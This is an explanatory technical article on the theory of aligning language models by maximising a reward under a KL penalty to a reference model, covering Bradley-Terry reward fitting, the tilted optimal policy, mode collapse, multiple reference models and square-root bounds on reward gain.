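# The theory of aligning language models by optimising a reward near a reference model

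## The problem: raising a reward without leaving the reference model

A language model first learns, in the longest stage of its training, to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Its developers want it to give accurate and helpful answers, and alignment training closes part of that gap. In the most common version, developers assign each response a number, called the reward, and adjust the model to produce responses with higher rewards. A penalty or a limit keeps the model close to the one it started from, called the reference model. How much the reward can increase under this constraint, and what happens to that gain when the reward is wrong, are mathematical questions, some of which have exact answers.

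A model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The theory mostly treats the whole response as a single action and the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning (learning from scores instead of from correct answers) means a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Alignment starts from a policy called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training changes it into $\pi$.

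### From comparisons to a reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) refined it for summaries of Reddit posts. The standard recipe follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following model InstructGPT. Hired labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them from about 13,000 examples. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the reference model. Labelers then ranked sampled responses to about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts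 that needed no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Labelers compare responses because people give inconsistent answers when asked for an absolute score, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials. Turning comparisons into numbers requires a model of how people choose. Most of the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which supposes that each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that a person who sees responses $a$ and $b$ prefers $a$ with probability

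$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,a)}}{e^{r^*(x,a)} + e^{r^*(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If $a$ has reward 2 and $b$ has reward 1, people choose $a$ in 73% of cases; with a gap of 3, they choose it in 95%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the formula follows from assuming that the judge sees each reward with random noise added, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the response whose noisy reward is higher. To fit a reward model $\hat r$, known as the proxy reward, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x, \text{winner}) - \hat r(x, \text{loser}))$ over the comparisons, which is logistic regression on differences in reward.

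The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves in one line that adding any constant $c(x)$ to all the rewards for a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so rewards of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1. A raw score therefore has no absolute meaning, and comparing scores between prompts is unsafe. This does not affect optimisation, because the constant shifts every policy's expected reward on that prompt by the same amount. Bradley-Terry does fix the scale of the reward, since a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Developers who rescale the scores afterwards, as Ziegler and colleagues did by setting their variance to 1, change what a given penalty strength means.

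Most theorems define the true reward as the $r^*$ that generates the labelers' choices. This reward may differ from what the developers wanted. The news summariser of Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, yet labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries for 84% of articles. The researchers suspected that some labelers had used copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, that shortcut is part of $r^*$, and a guarantee about $r^*$ does not cover the difference between what the labelers chose and what the developers wanted.

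### A price or a budget

The usual measure of distance from the reference model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's own responses of the log ratio of probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one (A) with reward 1 and a poor one (B) with reward 0. The reference model gives A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, while the trained policy gives each half the time. The divergence is then $0.5 \log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.9)$, or 0.51 nats.

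Alignment training then aims to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts, where the penalty strength $\beta$ is the price in reward of one nat. Since the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, software can charge for it as the text grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, and the penalty falls on each token. The other way to write the problem sets a budget of $\kappa$ nats instead of a price:

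$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \kappa.$$

The penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions. Suppose $\pi_\beta$ solves the penalised problem with coefficient $\beta$ and lies at distance $\kappa$ from the reference model. A policy within distance $\kappa$ with higher reward would have no larger a penalty, so it would beat $\pi_\beta$ on the penalised objective, which is a contradiction. Hence $\pi_\beta$ also solves the constrained problem with limit $\kappa$.

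For the converse, we can plot each policy as a point, with KL divergence on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical. Mixing two policies gives the average of their rewards and at most the average of their divergences, so the upper edge of the plot is a concave curve. Each point on the curve lies on a straight line that never goes below the curve, and the policy at that point is optimal when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ equals the line's slope. In the two-response example, the even split has the highest expected reward of any policy within 0.51 nats of the reference model. It is also the optimum at $\beta = 0.455$ (the optimum is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$). The curve becomes flat at 2.30 nats, where the policy always gives A; this is the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

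The mixing argument for this equivalence assumes that every probability distribution is available. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some distributions, and a mixture of two of these may not be among them. Also, using a single penalty coefficient across all prompts corresponds to limiting the average divergence from the reference model, so the model will diverge more on some prompts than on others.

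Ziegler and colleagues used both forms. For summaries they fixed $\beta$, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For stories in a given style they set a target of 6 or 10 nats and had the software raise $\beta$ whenever the model exceeded it. They set targets because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. For a fixed reward the penalised problem has a single optimum, so two runs that end at different distances cannot both have reached it.

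### Why stay close at all

The reward model was trained on responses written by the reference model or something near it. Its scores are unchecked on very different text, and training to raise them favours text that it scores too highly. Stiennon and colleagues give preventing this as one purpose of the penalty. In one experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the reward was a classifier's estimate that a passage sounded positive. They expected training without a constraint to produce incoherent text, because the reward did not measure coherence. The penalty was part of the task in that experiment, since it kept the text coherent by keeping the trained model near the reference model.

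Developers also want to keep the reference model's abilities. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a small KL divergence as a sign that these abilities have largely survived. They can suffer during training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models did worse than GPT-3 on benchmarks of question answering and French-to-English translation, a loss they called an alignment tax. Their training already included a KL penalty, and they greatly reduced the tax by also mixing in ordinary text prediction.

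Such losses can add little to the KL divergence because it averages over what the new policy produces, so it gives little weight to what the policy stops producing. In the example, dropping response A altogether gives a divergence of 0.11 nats, about a fifth of the divergence from raising its probability to one half. If A were the only response that showed a particular skill, the policy would lose that skill while staying close to the reference model.

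### Other measures of distance and success

An average of logarithms is also lenient towards large probability ratios. The coverage coefficient leaves the logarithm out:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

In the example, $C = 0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 0.56 = 2.78$. The chi-squared divergence is $C - 1$, here 1.78. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) defines the divergence as half this, so in its notation $C = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$. $C$ is the natural quantity to track when the reward is imperfect, because it limits how much the reward model's error can grow under another policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures that error as the mean squared difference between the modelled and true rewards over the reference model's responses. Under another policy,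 the average error can be up to $\sqrt{C}$ times the square root of this value. For the even split, that factor is 1.7. If the reference model gave A only once in a thousand times, it would be 16.

One measure of success is regret, the true reward of a chosen comparison policy minus that of the policy under study, so negative regret means the policy does better than the comparison. The even split earns 0.5. Its regret is 0.5 against a policy that always gives A, which earns 1, and −0.4 against the reference model, which earns 0.1. A regret figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the comparison policy, and a bound that holds against well-covered policies may still allow large regret against the best possible policy.

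Win rate is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to one from a comparison model, with ties counting half. If the judge always prefers A to B, the policy that splits evenly between them beats the reference model in 45% of pairs and ties in 50%, for a win rate of 0.70. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and picks A over B 73% of the time, the win rate drops to 0.59. Win rate doesn't measure the size of the reward gap between two responses, so a policy can raise it without raising expected reward.

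The table sets the example beside the same even split for a reference model that rarely gives A.

| Quantity for the even split | Reference gives A 10% of the time | Reference gives A 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.51 | 2.76 |
| Coverage coefficient | 2.78 | 250 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.78 | 249 |
| Regret against always giving A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win rate against the reference, judge always prefers A | 0.70 | 0.75 |

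Making A a hundred times rarer multiplies the KL divergence by about five and the coverage coefficient by ninety. So a limit on KL divergence can allow policies whose responses the reference model almost never produces, and the reward model has the least training data on those responses.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Some theorems concern the ideal optimum, which is the exact maximiser over all distributions for a given reward, reference model and $\beta$. For instance, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest gain in expected reward at each KL distance by letting $\beta$ vary. Such results do not involve training data or a training algorithm.

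Statistical guarantees bound the regret of a policy learned from a finite set of comparisons. In the main theorem of Huang, Zhan and colleagues, the number of comparisons sufficient for a regret of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ depends on the comparison policy. The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the class of models contains the optimum of their own penalised objective, and that the best fit within that class can be computed. The regret it bounds is a shortfall in reward alone. When $\varepsilon$ is instead the shortfall in reward minus the KL penalty, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports that a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ can be enough, which is a hundredfold reduction at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

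Most of the evidence on how close training algorithms get to the optimum comes from experiments. Ziegler and colleagues used the sentiment classifier as a known reward, so they could estimate the exact optimum by reweighting many samples from the reference model. After two million training samples, PPO was still clearly below that optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026, on summaries and on the safety of responses. PPO and a newer, related method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), achieved substantially less reward than the computed limit at the same distance from the reference model. Best-of-n, which draws several responses from the reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to the limit.

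## The exact optimum: the reference model reweighted by reward

The single optimum of the penalised problem has a formula that fits on one line. To derive it, take one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The expected reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

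The right-hand side would be a KL divergence if the denominators summed to one over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Replacing the denominator by $Z\,\pi_\beta(y)$ then gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

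Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution $\pi_\beta$ is the unique maximiser and the maximum value is $\beta \log Z$.

The same line gives the shortfall of every other policy:

$$J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The identity is exact and holds however the policy was obtained. Raising the penalised objective is therefore the same as reducing the policy's divergence from $\pi_\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that the gradient of the objective is $-\beta$ times the gradient of this divergence, and conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a way of matching a target distribution.

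The shortfall counts reward minus penalty, so a policy can earn more reward than $\pi_\beta$ and still fall short. Under a fixed KL budget, however, reward alone bounds how far a policy is from the optimum. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum's, then its KL divergence from the optimum is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$. When $\varepsilon/\beta$ is small, two methods that both meet these conditions must therefore produce similar distributions of responses. The bound loosens as $\beta$ shrinks, so a reward gap of 0.1 allows a divergence of 0.1 nats at $\beta = 1$ and 3.3 nats at $\beta = 0.03$.

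$Z$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real language model. The optimum therefore can't be calculated directly from the formula, and training only approximates it.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a poor one with reward 0, a fair one with reward 1 and an excellent one with reward 3. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, for an expected reward of 0.40. At $\beta = 1$ the reweighted values are

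$$0.70 \times e^0 = 0.700, \qquad 0.25 \times e^1 = 0.680, \qquad 0.05 \times e^3 = 1.004.$$

Their sum is $Z = 2.384$, and dividing by it gives the optimal probabilities 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421. The expected reward rises to 1.55 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.68 nats, so the penalised objective is 0.87, which equals $\log Z$.

| $\beta$ | Poor | Fair | Excellent | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
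|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.671 | 0.265 | 0.065 | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 3.00 | 2.98 |

We can check the shortfall identity on a policy that always gives the excellent response. Its reward is 3 and its KL divergence from the reference model is $\log(1/0.05) = 2.996$ nats, so its objective value at $\beta = 1$ is 0.004. This is 0.86 below the optimum, which matches the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy, $-\log 0.421 = 0.86$. The policy also does worse than the reference model, whose objective value is 0.40.

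The fair response becomes more likely as $\beta$ falls from 10 to 1, then almost disappears as $\beta$ falls further. Differentiating $\log \pi_\beta(y)$ with respect to $1/\beta$ gives $r(y)$ minus the expected reward of $\pi_\beta$. So lowering $\beta$ makes a response more likely only while its reward is above the policy's average, and the fair response starts to lose probability once that average rises past its reward.

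### What reweighting can and cannot change

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1)}{\pi_\beta(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If two responses to a prompt have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the optimum as in the reference model, at every $\beta$. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$.

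A response that the reference model never gives stays at probability zero, however high its reward. The output layer of a language model gives every token some probability, so true zeros are rare, but there is also a limit on how far a small probability can rise. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues write it, so it is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$. Hence

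$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \le \exp\left(\frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\beta}\right).$$

In the example at $\beta = 1$, the limit is $e^3$, or 20.1, and the largest actual ratio is 8.4. The coverage coefficient is an average of these ratios, so it has the same limit. Here it is 4.0. At $\beta = 0.25$ the limit is about 163,000, which is too loose to be useful, because a response with reference probability 0.05 can become at most 20 times more likely. The limit also holds only for the exact optimum, and other policies at the same KL divergence can exceed it.

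### The Bayesian reading

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and normalises. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, propose treating it as an actual Bayesian update. In their reading, the reference model is the prior over responses, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

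Their derivation assumes that rewards are zero or negative, so that $e^{r(y)}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. For example, the reward might be the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive. Conditioning the reference model on the event "the response is inoffensive" then gives exactly $\pi_\beta$ with $\beta = 1$, and $Z$ is the probability that a response sampled from the reference model is inoffensive. The penalised objective is the evidence lower bound, a standard lower bound on $\log Z$ that statisticians maximise when they cannot compute a posterior directly.

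In the three-response example, we can subtract 3 from every reward without changing the optimum, which makes $e^{r}$ at most 1. Suppose we draw 1,000 responses from the reference model and keep each with probability $e^{r}$. We keep about 35 of the 700 poor responses, 34 of the 250 fair ones and all 50 excellent ones. Their shares of the 119 kept responses are 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421. This method, called rejection sampling, samples from the optimum without any training, but it discards 88% of the responses even in this small example.

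Korbak and colleagues draw two lessons from the equivalence. Without the penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring response. They argue that this would be the wrong goal even for a perfect reward, because a language model should produce a range of text and its probabilities should reflect its uncertainty. They also separate the choice of target distribution from how to approximate it, so a developer who dislikes a trained model's behaviour can ask whether the target was wrong or training failed to approximate it well. They doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework, since methods that minimise a different divergence from the target, and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, achieve comparable results.

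The weak point of the analogy is $\beta$, because Bayes' rule has no adjustable temperature. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ squares the likelihood, as if we had observed the same evidence twice, and setting $\beta = 0.01$ counts it a hundred times. A reward fitted to comparisons is also not the logarithm of any event's probability, so the analogy doesn't determine a correct value for $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing such settings. They also credit the Bayesian form with keeping the model's text fluent and diverse, though both qualities depend on $\beta$.

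### When the optimum itself concentrates

Models often produce less varied text after reinforcement learning, a problem known as mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute this to the target distribution, the optimum of the objective, rather than to faulty optimisation or the direction of the KL penalty. They point out that the textbook description of this divergence as "mode-seeking" applies when the model family is too simple to represent the target, whereas a flexible model that minimises the divergence will reproduce all of the target's modes. If such a model's output lacks variety, the target may therefore lack it too.

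Their argument uses the ratio formula from two sections earlier. Take two responses that the reference model gives equally often, with rewards 0.1 apart. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, the optimal model gives the higher-reward response $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as often as the other. The factor is also large in older settings, such as the Reddit runs of Ziegler and colleagues. With their $\beta = 0.03$ and rewards of unit variance, a gap of one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about $3 \times 10^{14}$.

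When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, $\beta$ decides which response wins. Two responses are equally likely in the optimum when

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

In the three-response example, the excellent response overtakes the poor one as $\beta$ falls below $3/\log 14 = 1.14$. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, where a rare region had reward 1.0 and a more common one had 0.75. The formula predicted a crossover at $\beta = 0.132$, and the trained policy switched from favouring the common region to favouring the rare one between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

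Two other papers interpret the formula in opposite ways. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the penalty rules out collapse. The theorem is correct but implies very little about diversity in practice. In the three-response example at $\beta = 0.25$, the poor response appears only about once in 12,000 samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected reward itself, with the KL penalty only opposing it. This fits the table better, because the optimum concentrates as the penalty weakens.

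Tasks with checkable answers raise a different problem. Developers usually give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. Lowering $\beta$ then removes wrong answers but leaves the ratios between correct ones untouched, so a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives stays rare relative to the others. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the KL penalty does not help, although it produces a different optimum. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness directly, does change these ratios. With a bonus of strength $\eta$ the optimum becomes

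$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\, e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)},$$

so at $\eta = \beta$ a ratio of 100 to 1 between two correct answers shrinks to 10 to 1.

To test the argument on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to output a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one of the two answers. In most of these runs that answer was 1, which the original model was more likely to give.

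When the two answers earn equal reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's balance between 1 and 2, so it does not push a moderate preference to certainty or favour 2 when the reference model favours 1. Runs that collapsed had therefore moved away from the optimum, unless the original preference was already extreme. The result supports only part of the argument, because it explains why the objective did not favour evening out the two answers, but something in the training process must account for much of the collapse.

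Their remedy changes the reward so that all good responses are equally likely at the new optimum. They choose a reward threshold for good responses and an anchor $z$, usually the good response with the highest probability under the reference model. Every good response $y$ then receives the reward $r(z) + \beta\,(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which exactly cancels the differences in probability under the reference model. The drawback is that differences in reward above the threshold no longer count. With this change, many runs on the integer task gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. On open-ended questions, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method scored higher than two standard algorithms on a reward model that was not used in its training. Its gains in diversity were less consistent. A count of distinct answers rose from about 3.9 to between 4.1 and 4.6, with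 standard errors near 0.25, while a measure based on meaning did not improve.

### Several reference models

A developer may want to stay close to more than one model, such as a general assistant and a specialist. The natural objective charges for a weighted average of the divergences, $\sum_i \alpha_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$, with weights that sum to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. The weighted sum of the terms $\log \pi_i(y)$ is the logarithm of a product, so the earlier derivation goes through with that product in place of the reference model:

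$$\pi(y) \propto \Big(\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i}\Big)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The product is a weighted geometric mean, which favours responses that the models agree on. Suppose one model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a second gives them 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. With equal weights, the combined reference gives them 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, so the response with moderate probability under both models ranks first. Under a plain average it would rank last, at 0.25 against 0.375 for each of the others. If any one model gives a response probability zero, the combined reference does too. Adding reference models therefore narrows the range of available responses, even though the paper's stated motive is to broaden it. Penalising the divergences in the opposite direction leads to the plain average, which keeps every response that at least one model can produce. The paper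 gives proofs of these results but does not test them on trained models.

### Predicting the optimum for a new reward

Products also appear when one combines rewards. Suppose that policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ are the exact optima for rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, with a common reference model and a common $\beta$. Each ratio $\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is then proportional to $e^{r_k/\beta}$. For a new reward $\sum_k \alpha_k r_k$, the optimum is

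$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha_k}.$$

Applying the formula with one policy and a weight of 2 to the three-response optimum at $\beta = 1$ gives probabilities of 0.031, 0.081 and 0.888, which is the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this rule to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning on a new reward without running it. The method scores a small set of responses with the new reward, then fits the weights $\alpha_k$ by linear regression of those scores on the old rewards or, if these are unavailable, on the policies' log-ratios $\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The log-ratios can replace the rewards because each trained policy is exactly optimal for the reward implied by its log-ratio, even if training never reached the optimum of the intended reward. The method generates text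 by combining the models' probabilities one token at a time. This is an approximation, because the formula normalises over whole responses and the method normalises after every token.

Most of the tests used Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters). For combinations of reward models, the composed policy achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain of a policy trained directly on the combination. On mathematics problems, where the reward mixed correctness with response length, its accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's and its average length within 15 tokens. The best single policy differed from the trained policy by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy or 88 tokens in length. For 20 simple rewards computed from the text, such as formality and vocabulary, the composed policy moved too little from the reference model because the training recipe had discarded the rewards'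 scale. A correction that needs no further training raised its share of the trained policy's reward gain to 83% to 100%.

Policies with similar rewards did not always behave similarly. When the component policies came from GRPO, the composed policy was closer in KL divergence to the directly trained one than the reference model was, for all 32 combinations. With components from direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed comparisons, this held for only 13 of 32, although the rewards matched well. The result of Yang and colleagues implies that two nearly optimal policies with the same reward and the same distance from the reference model cannot differ much, so if two policies match on both but still differ substantially, at least one is probably some way from the optimum.

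The method can also work for a reward that is not a combination of the old ones, if the new policy's log-ratio is close to a combination of the old log-ratios. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the 20 policies varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards that produced them. In their most practical test, they combined five policies trained on small reward models to predict the policy that training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family would produce. The prediction matched the reward gain of direct training and was closer to the directly trained policy than a second training run was.

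To judge in advance whether a prediction is usable, they measure how much of the new reward's variation the old log-ratios explain on responses left out of the regression. They count a prediction as failed if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. Of the 23 predictions that scored high on this measure, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 that scored low. The score depends on the sampled responses, so it can miss a rare, highly rewarded response that training would find but that is not among the samples.

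## How much reward a given distance can buy

Suppose the reward is correct, so that a higher score always means a better response. The concave curve from the first section shows the greatest expected reward any policy can reach at each KL divergence from the reference model. The vertical gap between a policy and the curve is how much more expected reward is possible at the same KL divergence. The tilted distributions $\pi_\beta$ trace the curve, so their formula gives its exact shape.

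### The curve and its slope

As the previous section showed, no policy can earn more than $\beta \log Z$ on the penalised objective. $Z$ depends on $\beta$, so we can write it as $Z_\beta$. For a policy at a distance of $\kappa$ nats, the same fact reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \beta\kappa + \beta \log Z_\beta \qquad \text{for every } \beta > 0.$$

For a fixed $\beta$, the right-hand side is the straight line of slope $\beta$ that touches the curve at $\pi_\beta$. The curve therefore follows the lowest of these lines at each distance:

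$$R(\kappa) = \min_{\beta > 0}\,\big[\beta\kappa + \beta \log Z_\beta\big].$$

The slope $\beta$ is the rate at which reward increases with distance from the reference model. In the three-response example of the previous section, with rewards 0, 1 and 3, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ lies 0.68 nats from the reference model, and moving an extra hundredth of a nat adds about 0.01 to the reward. At 2.98 nats, where $\beta = 0.25$, the same extra distance adds a quarter as much.

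How the curve bends depends on the variance of the reward. The derivative of the expected reward of $\pi_\beta$ with respect to $1/\beta$ is the variance of the reward under $\pi_\beta$. In the example, this variance is 0.54 under the reference model, rises to 1.68 at $\beta = 1$, and drops below 0.01 at $\beta = 0.25$, where the policy almost always gives the excellent response and lowering $\beta$ further changes very little.

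### The square-root bound

The exact curve depends on the whole distribution of rewards under the reference model, through $Z_\beta$. A limit on how often extreme rewards occur is enough for an upper bound. A reward with mean $\mu$ under the reference model is called sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t(r(y) - \mu)}\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2 t^2}{2} \qquad \text{for every real } t.$$

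A Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this with equality. Roughly, the condition requires that rewards far from the mean be no more common than they would be under a Gaussian. Setting $t = 1/\beta$ and substituting into the equation of the line gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \le \beta\kappa + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This holds for every $\beta$, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2\kappa}$. The two terms are then equal, and their sum is the square-root bound:

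$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound under this condition on the tails, and a later version by Mroueh and Nitsure keeps the condition. The bound covers every policy, however it was trained, so a better algorithm cannot beat it. Doubling the largest possible gain in reward takes four times the distance. With $\sigma = 1$, the reward can rise by at most 2 units at a distance of 2 nats and by at most 4 at 8 nats.

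The parameter $\sigma$ can be larger than the standard deviation. In the three-response example, the standard deviation is 0.73, and using it as $\sigma$ in the formula at 0.68 nats gives a limit of 0.86, below the actual gain of 1.15. The smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the definition is about 1.08, which gives a valid limit of 1.26. If we know only that the rewards lie between 0 and 3, we can use $\sigma = 1.5$, because every bounded reward is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma$ equal to half its range. This gives a limit of 1.75.

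Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic, since reward models usually end in a linear layer whose output has no fixed limit. But if responses have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so their rewards lie in a finite range. Every such reward is technically sub-Gaussian, though $\sigma$ may be so large that the bound is useless.

### Heavier tails

If high rewards are more common than under a Gaussian, the same distance can buy more. The sub-gamma condition replaces the right-hand side of the definition with $\sigma^2t^2/(2(1-ct))$, for $t$ between 0 and $1/c$. Repeating the minimisation gives

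$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})} + c\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and at large distances the linear term dominates.

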